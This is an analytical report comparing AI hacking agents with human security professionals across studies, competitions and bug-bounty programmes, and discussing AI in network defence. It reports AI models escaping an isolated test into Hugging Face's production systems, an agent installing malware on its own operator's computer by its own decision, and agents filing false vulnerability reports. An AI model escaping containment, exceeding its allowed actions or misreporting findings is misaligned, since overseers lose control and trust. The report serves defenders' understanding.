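| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, mainly GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

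The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten professionals, one of them by just 0.2 points.

The best professional scored more than four times as much as the lowest-scoring one, so "as good as a professional" can describe very different levels of skill. The top scorer also had a head start, having studied the university's public systems before receiving the computer that the researchers provided.

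The cost comparison is less favourable to AI than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a cost of $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS, against $60 for a professional. But the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, and the version that placed second cost $59 an hour. The $60 is based on an average US salary, though, and the researchers paid their own participants about $200 an hour. At the prices they paid, the second-placed version of ARTEMIS cost about $66 per valid vulnerability and the best professional about $154. The ARTEMIS figure excludes the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times and could stop them.

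ARTEMIS benefited from running up to eight agents in parallel. Whenever a scan turned up something promising, it sent one agent to investigate while the others carried on. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

The best professionals tended to use one weakness to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. On one system, ARTEMIS reported minor configuration mistakes but missed a flaw that gave control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw, which was easier to reach through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every human gave up on because their browsers would not open its page.

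ARTEMIS was also more likely to report vulnerabilities that didn't exist. It sometimes counted a redirect back to the login page as a successful login. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings.

The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each one at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing the vulnerabilities rather than exploiting them.

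Later research found a related weakness. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that between the stages of an attack, agents lose track of login details, open sessions and routes. Taking over a domain depends on this information, though a review of that size probably includes many studies of older models.

The university study is a year old, and its models are much less capable than those that took control of AISI's Zero Energy domain in every completed run. Current agents would probably do better against the same ten people. But the study also gives a reason to be careful about results from test networks, because Incalmo, the toolset that worked well on simulated networks, stalled early on the university's network and found nothing, even with a newer model.

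The study covers whether people and agents reached a goal and what resources they used, though the goal was to find vulnerabilities, not to take over a domain. It doesn't measure stealth, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Observers watched for effects on other systems, including outages, damaged data and locked accounts, and saw none from either people or agents.

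The sample of ten people and a handful of AI runs was too small to test the difference between them statistically. Ten hours is also short for this work, since most penetration tests take one to two weeks. The professionals submitted findings throughout their time, so a longer test might have changed the ranking.

### Hacking competitions

Competitions involve many more people, but their tasks are usually much smaller than attacking a company network. In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a contest between AI agents and human hackers run by Hack The Box, a company that trains security specialists. Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges but placed 30th out of 161 teams, so many other teams must have done about as well.

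Hack The Box set a harder test in November 2025. Its NeuroGrid competition lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges in nine fields, from cryptography-related work on blockchains to reverse engineering programs. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report for security managers, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 441 human teams and 87 AI teams solved at least one.

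The company's headline figure is that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. It is an average of the ratios for the individual challenges, and it includes the 517 human teams that solved nothing, some of which may have quit after looking at one problem. Among the top 5% of teams on each side, the ratio was 1.69.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Part of this gap could come from the number of teams, because the best of 958 human teams is likely to be stronger than the best of 120 AI teams even if the two groups are equally good on average. But that doesn't explain the whole gap, because there were three challenges that no AI team solved. Even a team that solved every challenge any AI team solved would have finished with 33.

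AI had a clearer advantage in speed. In the top 5%, AI teams took about a quarter as long as human teams to solve a typical challenge, though this comparison may rest on as few as six of the 120 AI teams. Across the whole field, Hack The Box compared the median time for each challenge and calculated that AI teams were 43% faster. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reported that they were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a few AI teams were very slow, since they would raise the average but barely change the median.

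Hack The Box's explanation is that people are better at creative work, but the results fit this only partly. The AI advantage was largest on medium challenges, at 3.89 times the human rate, and fell to a still large 2.97 times on hard ones. It was smallest in forensics, the reconstruction of past incidents, which is usually considered methodical work. Hack The Box also sells training for the human experts its report urges companies to keep.

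An autonomous agent did poorly in a more recent contest, the Codegate final in Seoul in July 2026. The "AI Hacker", developed with the Korean research university KAIST, competed as a guest (*Mind against machine*, The Korea Times, 2026). It placed 18th in the open division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, on the Korean news site Newsway). Twenty teams had qualified for that final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*), so the agent finished ahead of only two or three of them.

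The 20 teams were among the strongest from a field of more than 3,300 people, so 18th place is better than it sounds. The teams that beat the agent also used AI. According to Newsway, the outcome depended on how well teams combined several AI models.

### People with AI, and AI without people

Results often don't separate autonomous agents from professionals who use AI. The "AI teams" in the NeuroGrid report had people who could supervise and redirect the agents, though how much they did so varied. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that placed fifth among the AI entrants with 38 of 45 flags. Its owner solved nothing by hand, but he started the agents, noticed when they stopped, and prompted them to try something else when they gave up.

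That encouragement counts as human help. Fifth place shows that an agent can do almost all the technical work in a contest like this, but not how far this agent would have got without its owner.

In a later Hack The Box competition, people and agents competed on the same teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, from August 2026, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent. Across the event, agents held 2.7% of accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours in 2024.

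AI may not explain all of this. Strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools, and the challenges and entrants also changed over those years. Hack The Box itself told ITPro, in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, that the findings do not establish that AI made the teams better.

Hacking contests in which agents do nearly everything are already common. At the 2026 BSidesSF competition in San Francisco, the top ten teams had fully automated how they solved challenges, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). Sixteen teams solved every challenge, whereas in 2025 only the winner had come close. Teams solved most challenges within minutes of release. People still built and ran these systems, but they used their skill to prepare the agents rather than to solve the challenges themselves.

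A person's skill still affects how well they do with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that many teams planned to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it whole tasks once the timed competition began. Delegating worked better for experts, who gave the assistant more technical detail, than for beginners, some of whom kept repeating the same request in the hope of a better answer.

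Professional hackers who don't use AI at all are becoming hard to find. According to 이's *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*, DEF CON, one of the most prestigious hacking competitions, penalised AI-only solving in its May 2026 qualifying round but allowed unrestricted AI in the August final. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* describes a September 2026 survey by the penetration testing company Cobalt in which 98% of testers said they used AI at least a little. A comparison between Bulavin's agents and "professionals" would therefore have to specify which tools the professionals could use.

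### An hour and less than $20

RAND, a US research organisation, has published a comparison in which most of the human participants were not professionals. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking tasks that included three complete attack chains. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI chatbots. Some participants were novices, while others had technical experience and in some cases a background in security.

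Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and five for the technical group, but the researchers found that differences in completing the chains were generally too small to rule out chance. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that it solved each one in less than an hour, while people had been given eight hours. The computation for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real hacking knowledge, and intervened only when processes froze.

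This is strong evidence that an agent can do things that its user can't. It doesn't compare the agent with professionals, and it doesn't show that people had been holding the AI back in the first study, because the later models were also stronger. At least one result was also easier than it should have been, because the model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

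The savings look even larger in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), which compares an agent framework called CAI with human experts on 54 challenges. CAI's model calls cost $109, while the equivalent human labour would have cost $17,218, based on roughly 355 hours at €45 an hour. The $109 does not include the work of building CAI. The paper concludes that CAI was at least as fast as the experts but did not match their strategic reasoning.

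These studies leave little doubt that agents can be much cheaper and faster than people on well-defined tasks. They provide almost no evidence about stealth or damage to other systems, because an isolated challenge usually has no defenders and no other systems to damage. RAND's researchers call for tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

### Twenty-three teams at Standoff 17

Bulavin's employer also has plenty of evidence about human attackers. Its Standoff 17 cyberbattle took place in Moscow from 16 to 19 June 2026. SecurityLab reported that 23 attacking teams from six countries caused 245 critical events in seven industries of the exercise's fictional state.

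That is almost 11 per team, but the total includes an event again each time another team achieves it. In telecommunications, 74 successes covered only nine different events. The main target was the energy industry, where one team shut down every electrical substation with a chain of 20 actions. A second team later achieved the same result.

None of the 23 teams succeeded against the digital replica of Vkusno i Tochka, a Russian fast-food chain. Their nine tasks there included creating fake orders, disabling the self-service kiosks and getting into administrator accounts. Standoff 365 had presented the replica to businesses as an example of how they could test their systems.

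Comparing the agents' result with these human attacks would be misleading, because the attackers faced different networks and had different goals. The agents took a whole domain in four hours, which looks impressive next to the 23 teams of skilled people who failed to get into administrator accounts in four days. But the agents only obtained some permissions, whereas people blacked out an entire electricity grid in another attack.

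The times aren't comparable either. Four days was the length of the whole competition, during which each team could attack many targets, not the time any one attack took. Some teams may have taken control of a domain within hours on the way to a critical event, but the published results don't include those intermediate steps.

The human teams also faced nine Russian teams, which defended parts of the range and detected 551 incidents. The team protecting the IT sector took an average of 19 minutes to detect one. It is unknown whether anyone was looking for Bulavin's agents. The human teams at Standoff 17 may well have used AI, since many professionals do.

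Positive Technologies could make a much better comparison by running its agents against the fast-food replica with the same starting access, time limit and defenders as the 23 teams. If the agents got into the administrator accounts there, they would have done something those skilled teams tried and failed to do.

### Where people may still be ahead

The table shows which of the measures each comparison covers.

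| Comparison | Goal | Resources | Stealth | Effects on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Vulnerabilities found | Hours and running costs | Not measured | Observers saw no harm |
| Hack The Box, November 2025 | Challenges solved | Time only | Not measured | Not measured |
| RAND, as reported by Sperisen and colleagues | Challenges solved | Time and computation | Not measured | Not measured |
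| Standoff 17, as reported by SecurityLab | Critical events | Length of the event only | Total detections by defenders | Not reported |
| Four-hour test | Domain control | Time only | Unknown | Unknown |

There is good evidence that AI agents work quickly, cost little per attempt and can follow many leads at once without forgetting any through tiredness. There is also good evidence that the best human hackers are more thorough, but it comes mostly from late 2025, and the results from RAND and BSidesSF suggest that this lead has shrunk considerably on self-contained challenges. It may last longer on large networks, where an attacker has to notice that a small weakness in one place opens the way to something else.

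Discretion is the human advantage with the least evidence. None of these studies measured whether people set off fewer alarms than agents, though it seems reasonable to expect that they would, since an experienced tester can decide to leave a fragile server alone or wait until the night shift. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much worse at avoiding detection than at attacking networks, but there is no score for professionals on the same tests to compare it with. The 551 incidents at Standoff 17 show that skilled people get noticed too, although competitors racing to score points have less reason to be careful than a spy would.

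Only 2% of the professional testers in Cobalt's survey were comfortable letting AI carry out a multi-step attack unsupervised. Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, told IT Brew that those 2% probably weren't the best testers. This is evidence of how much testers trust AI more than of how capable it is, and both Cobalt and the testers have an interest in keeping people involved. But a tester who breaks a client's payroll system has to answer for it, so the caution is understandable even if the agents are equally skilled.

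## What the result means for defenders

An attack that takes over a domain in four hours leaves defenders half a working day to notice and stop it. Some people in the industry conclude that human defenders are now too slow and that companies must automate their defence. After the three-hour intrusion, Denis Goydenko of Positive Technologies told CNews that the old level of automation is no longer enough if attacks develop without constant human involvement, and that defenders need tools that work at a comparable speed. His company sells such tools, but his argument still deserves an answer.

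### From faster attacks to automated defence

The argument's first claim is that attacks now take hours, and this is clearly true of some. Uren (2026) reported in a security newsletter that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Agents have also taken over domains outside test networks. According to CNews, Kaspersky Lab's researchers described attackers who used a tool built on a language model to automate whole attacks on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa, from first surveying the network to taking over the domain.

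Most attacks still don't involve AI. The business daily Vedomosti reported that Positive Technologies put the share that did at 5.6% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.1%. Agents also fail often. In a September trial by Standoff 365 and the training company CyberED, only 33 of 310 agents completed a full training attack chain (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*). Defenders still have to plan for the agents that succeed, because failed attempts do an attacker little harm.

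The argument also assumes that people can't react within a few hours, which depends on whether anyone is at work. At the Standoff 17 cyberbattle, the team protecting the IT sector took an average of 19 minutes to detect an incident, which would leave most of a four-hour attack remaining. But those defenders were expecting to be attacked. If agents enter the imaginary manufacturer's network at 1 a.m. on a Saturday and set off an alarm at 1:20, the security staff may not see it until Monday at 9 a.m., more than 55 hours later. Either automation or a night shift would help in that case.

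McKerchar, the chief information security officer of the security company Sophos, argues in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that defenders' existing alarms can catch agents. He was writing about an incident in July 2026, in which two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He writes that the attack was "loud" and that detections already in place caught it. The agents exploited vulnerabilities, stole login details and used them to move to other systems, much as human intruders do. McKerchar therefore recommends familiar measures, such as blocking common attack techniques, protecting accounts and exposing fewer systems to the internet.

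He also thinks stealth will be hard for models to learn. There is no public collection of texts on how to stay hidden, and training on programming tasks doesn't reward a model for going unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra did poorly in Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, which fits this view.

But a noisy attack still succeeds if nobody acts in time. At Hugging Face, the agents got into the production systems despite the alarms. Goydenko called the three-hour intrusion very noisy too, and the attackers still stole confidential data.

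Suppose the manufacturer's first alarm comes 20 minutes into an attack, an analyst takes 90 minutes to reach it in her queue, and she needs another hour to work out what is happening. She would then have 70 minutes left to cut the intruders off if the attack takes four hours, but would be 50 minutes too late if it takes two. An earlier alarm would save her at most 20 minutes, while a shorter queue could save her up to 90.

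It is also risky to assume that agents will stay noisy. Investigators mostly study attacks that somebody noticed, so quiet agents may be missing from their evidence. A person can also supply the stealth that agents lack. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026), the Japanese edition of its annual AI report, describes an attacker who, in May 2026, had about a dozen agents write malware and test it against three companies' security software. In days rather than weeks, the agents produced more than 70 ways of evading it. The attacker later used these to steal data and deploy ransomware. The example is more credible because Sophos sells one of the three products and so has reason to stress that existing defences work.

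Even if defenders need to be faster, that doesn't mean an AI system should make the decisions. Software can sort alarms, investigate them, recommend a response or carry one out, and these tasks carry very different risks. A program that wrongly cuts off the payroll server on payday disrupts the company even if there is no attacker. Ksenia Kalember of the security firm ShiftLeft Security told Kommersant in September that the critical distinction is between AI that advises and AI that acts. Others in the industry told the newspaper that it was too early to let AI decide.

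Companies can also automate only some actions. The manufacturer could let a program disconnect a single laptop immediately, since a mistake would inconvenience one employee, but require a person's approval before it acts on a domain controller. A fixed rule could disconnect the laptop without AI. Many security teams already keep a person involved. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 58% of one group of specialists said AI could act only with human approval, and 9% said it could act independently, according to Darktrace's *Chapter 3*. Executives were more likely than other staff to believe their AI could act independently.

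The four-hour test supports the case for a faster response, but it can't show how fast defenders have to be, since nobody has said whether anyone was defending the network. AISI similarly said in May that its own results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, Help Net Security reported.

### Telling agents from people

In the October 2026 exercise on the Standoff range, the organisers scored defending teams by the damage to an imaginary business and offered a separate prize for telling AI attackers from human ones. Thorough evidence counted most when personal data leaked, while speed mattered more when equipment failed. The winning team, NullSec, preserved the most profit, according to CNews.

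The team beCloud won the prize for identifying attackers but did not finish in the overall top three. This is slight evidence that a team can limit the damage without being the best at identifying the attacker. McKerchar also argues that it matters surprisingly little whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

The published results don't include beCloud's accuracy. There were only two possible answers, so a team that guessed would be right about half the time if the attacks were evenly split. The most accurate team might therefore have been excellent or only a little better than chance. The organisers could settle this by publishing the number of attacks and how many each team got right.

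Recognising an agent could still help during an attack. If defenders know the intruder is trying several routes at once and fixing each failure in seconds, they have less reason to block one route and wait. Recognising one may matter more afterwards, when investigators try to work out who was responsible, because they often identify a hacking group by its usual tools and habits. Positive Technologies says agents make this harder because they create and change their tools during the attack and don't always follow a familiar sequence of steps.

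Safeguards on AI models can also hinder investigators who want to use them. After the July incident, Hugging Face struggled to analyse the attack with leading American models because the safeguards stopped the models from examining malicious code. According to McKerchar, the investigators switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

### How well AI defends

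Little public evidence supports Bulavin's favourable verdict on MaxPatrol O2 after the October exercise. The system collected information about each attack, reconstructed how it unfolded and prepared material for a response, but as Antipov points out, the organisers published neither a separate ranking nor a comparable score for it.

The company told Vedomosti that MaxPatrol O2 closes 68% of incidents in 15 to 20 seconds. Machine-learning programs first remove false alarms, and an AI agent then examines harder cases. When the system doesn't close an incident that quickly, the agent gives human analysts a conclusion with an explanation in less than 15 minutes. The company wants to reduce the share of incidents that people have to examine to 10%.

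These are a vendor's figures, but savings of that size would matter. Suppose the manufacturer's security centre receives 500 incidents a day and an analyst spends ten minutes on each, or about 83 hours in total. If software closed 68% of them, about 27 hours of work would remain. At the 10% target, about eight hours would remain, which is one person's working day. Fifteen minutes of preparation is also short compared with a four-hour attack.

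The 68% figure measures how many incidents MaxPatrol O2 closed, not how many it judged correctly. If only one of the 500 incidents were a real attack, a program that closed 340 at random would also reach 68%, and it would dismiss the real attack 68% of the time. MaxPatrol O2 is surely much better than that, but customers need to know how many real attacks it has closed by mistake. Closing an incident also doesn't necessarily mean that the system stopped an attacker.

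The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, held in the United States in April 2026, provides more independent evidence. Student teams protect a company network from professional hackers. According to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*, they must also keep services such as websites and email running and do office jobs such as setting up new services. Each of the ten student teams had won a regional contest. Anthropic entered an eleventh team made up of AI agents.

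The agents worked with little help from Anthropic's employees and finished seventh of 11, according to *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. As many as 32 agents competed against student teams of eight people each. Anthropic reported that in March 2025 Claude placed sixth of nine in one region's round of the same competition. Seventh place among regional winners is probably a better result, although the attackers and networks were different.

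The ranking only roughly compares the agents with the students, because the teams did not all face the same opponents. Two of the professional hackers, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the agents' team while their colleagues attacked the students. Cowen and Anderson also relied heavily on Claude Code, so both sides used Anthropic's technology. The models available in April were also much less capable than those of November.

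The attackers' agents showed why defenders feel they need speed but hesitate to hand over control to agents. While Cowen was buying lunch, one of his agents noticed that a defending team had installed new software. It found the default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. Another attacker, Dan Borges, watched one of his agents install malware on his own computer because it had decided this was a good way to study the malware. A defending agent with the same judgement and an administrator's rights could do a lot of harm.

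Security staff in Russia are divided about how useful AI is in defence. In a late October 2026 survey reported in CNews' *27% ИБ-специалистов считают ИИ в средствах защиты переоцененным трендом* (2026), 27% called AI in protective software an overrated trend. Only 10% called AI attacks overrated, and 34% said the attacks had grown faster or larger than they expected that year. If their budgets fell by a third, 58% said their main priority would be to keep their team of specialists.

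### Convincing reports of flaws that don't exist

Bulavin praised agents for speeding up code analysis but warned about their false findings. According to Life.ru's summary, those false findings are why people still make the final decisions. His figures for his own platform support both points.

Standoff Bug Bounty accepted 4,700 reports in the first nine months of 2026, up 48% from 3,200 in the same period of 2025, Kommersant reported. Confirmed flaws of high or critical severity rose 68%, from 792 to 1,334. Their share of accepted reports rose from about 25% to 28%, so the growth didn't come from hackers submitting more trivial findings. More participants or more companies could explain some of it, but faster analysis with AI probably helped.

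The total number of reports grew much faster. The platform received 18,400 in those nine months, 126% more than in all of 2025, so it must have received about 8,100 that year. If those arrived at a steady rate, about 6,100 came in the first nine months. The platform accepted roughly half of them, compared with about a quarter in 2026, so the number it didn't accept rose nearly fivefold, from about 2,900 to 13,700. These were not necessarily all false, since some may have been duplicates or still awaiting a decision. But if each took an hour to check, they would have occupied about ten full-time reviewers for the nine months.

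Other programmes have reduced or stopped rewards:

- curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty in January 2026. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said the flood of reports put a heavy load on the people handling them. The project had once received seven AI-generated reports in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).
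- Intel stopped paying cash rewards on the platform Intigriti in September, Kommersant reported.
- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme on 1 October, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. It promised an update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

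Keverenge (2026) points out in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs. The two positions are compatible because Google has to deal with its own agents' mistakes and can improve or stop those agents. The thousands of strangers who run agents in the hope of a reward lose almost nothing by sending a false report, but it takes up the time of Google's engineers.

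Inexperienced users cause much of the problem. Alexander Kolesov of Innostage described people from other fields who ask an AI tool to break a website and then bombard the platforms with whatever it produces. But McKerchar told the Financial Times that agents sometimes mislead experienced researchers too, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Kaspersky Lab also found descriptions of non-existent vulnerabilities with malware attached, CNews reported.

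Platforms can limit the number of reports, but a simple limit also blocks good ones. Apple's cap on how many reports researchers could have open at once initially stopped a startup from reporting a genuine macOS flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Apple later contacted the researchers and fixed the flaw. BugBounty.Ru, a Russian competitor of Standoff, applies its limits mainly to new accounts and also considers a researcher's past work.

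A false report is hard to dismiss because a language model can describe an imaginary flaw as fluently as a real one. A reviewer has to reproduce the attack to tell whether the flaw exists. Another AI system can do some of this checking, but ARTEMIS, the multi-agent system in the university study, had a component for checking findings and still submitted false ones. A flaw can also be real in the code but harmless in practice, for instance because the company never uses the affected function, so somebody who knows the system has to judge whether it matters.

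Even correct reports don't make anyone safer until somebody fixes the flaw. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that partners in its Project Glasswing had used AI to find many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough. A list of 200 suspected weaknesses could make the imaginary manufacturer's domain less secure for a while, if its three administrators spend a month on the false ones.

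### The Positive Technologies and ITMO study

In December 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg published a study comparing the use of AI in cyberattack and defence. The researchers examined 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks, as well as dark web forums. In five of the 55 cases, models acted autonomously or nearly so, CNews reported.

The five cases include attackers' operations, legal searches for vulnerabilities, and tests in which agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into real systems, so not all of them are crimes. Companies and researchers are more likely to document unusual cases, so five in 55 does not mean that 9% of AI attacks are autonomous.

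Still, any such cases are a change from what the company said six months earlier. In June, its analyst Roman Reznikov said that even the most advanced models could not carry out fully autonomous attacks, according to CNews. By then, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company without human help. Reznikov may have meant real attacks on defended networks, but either way his statement was soon out of date.

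The study forecasts how large a task agents will be able to complete on their own by December 2027, measured by the time a human expert would need. The estimate is about 24 hours if progress slows, 48 hours if it continues at the current rate and 80 hours if it accelerates.

The study's middle forecast is close to a rough projection from an estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated that models from early 2026 could complete three-hour tasks half the time, and that this task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that rate continued for the 22 months to December 2027, the length would reach about 44 hours.

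But the starting point depends heavily on how much computation the model may use. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens, the estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. From 10.5 hours, the same growth would lead to about 150 hours, well beyond the study's highest forecast. Some evidence already makes the slow scenario look too low. By May 2026, 19 months before the forecast date, Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones in most of its attempts. That exercise represents about 20 hours of expert work, though it covers only one weakly defended network.

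The study estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks five to 13 months later. Others have found a shorter delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published on 16 October 2026, estimates six to seven months. That estimate is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that led the open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

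The delay gives defenders time to prepare. An AI company can watch for misuse of a closed model and block an account, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can often remove that model's safeguards. In AISI's November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected domain every time. Counting from those tests, an open model of similar ability would appear between April and December 2027 based on the study's range, or in May or June based on Epoch AI's range. But AISI warns that the past delay doesn't show whether open models will match the biggest recent jumps.

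Cost may not deter attackers for long either. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Much of the special "hacker AI" that criminals buy is less impressive. The researchers found sellers charging $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models. They examined the leaked code of one service, which had more than 4,000 registered users and about 200 paying customers. The service used an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. It based its answers on public articles about security, and the automatic scanning and virus generation it advertised did not exist.

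The researchers compared the features of 20 foreign and seven Russian SIEM systems, which collect records from across a company's network and raise alarms. Seventeen of the foreign products had AI assistants that help analysts search the records, write summaries or examine incidents. Only seven of those 17 also used AI to respond to attacks, two more did so with reservations, and the other eight did not advertise the function. The comparison did not measure how well the products work.

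Alexey Novikov, the managing director of Positive Technologies, said in January that AI in defence was lagging, especially in big corporations, because they take a long time to implement new systems (TASS, *Positive Technologies predicts future battle between AI hackers, cyberdefenders*). If a company takes a year to introduce a product, open models could easily catch up before it finishes.

Intruders can also target an AI agent that defends a network. The study divides the threats to AI agents into nine classes, including false information planted in an agent's memory, tampering with its instructions and loss of the ability to stop it. If the manufacturer gives a defending agent the right to block accounts and disconnect computers across the domain, an intruder who takes control of it can lock out the administrators. The manufacturer would need to limit the agent's rights and keep a way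 to switch it off that doesn't depend on the domain.
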